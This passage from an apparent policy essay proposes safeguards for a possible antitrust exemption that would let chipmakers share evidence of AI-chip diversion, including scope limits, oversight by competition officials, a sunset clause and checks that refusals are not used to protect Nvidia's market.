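If Congress still wanted an exemption, it should cover only evidence of diversion, such as a customer's owners, false delivery addresses and the serial numbers of missing chips. It should not cover prices, production plans or future products. A competition official should attend the meetings, newcomers should be able to join, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. Refused customers would need a quick way to challenge the evidence. Competition officials could compare the refusals with AMD's and Google's customer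 lists. If recent customers of Nvidia's rivals appeared unusually often among the refusals, officials would have reason to investigate whether the warnings were protecting Nvidia's market.
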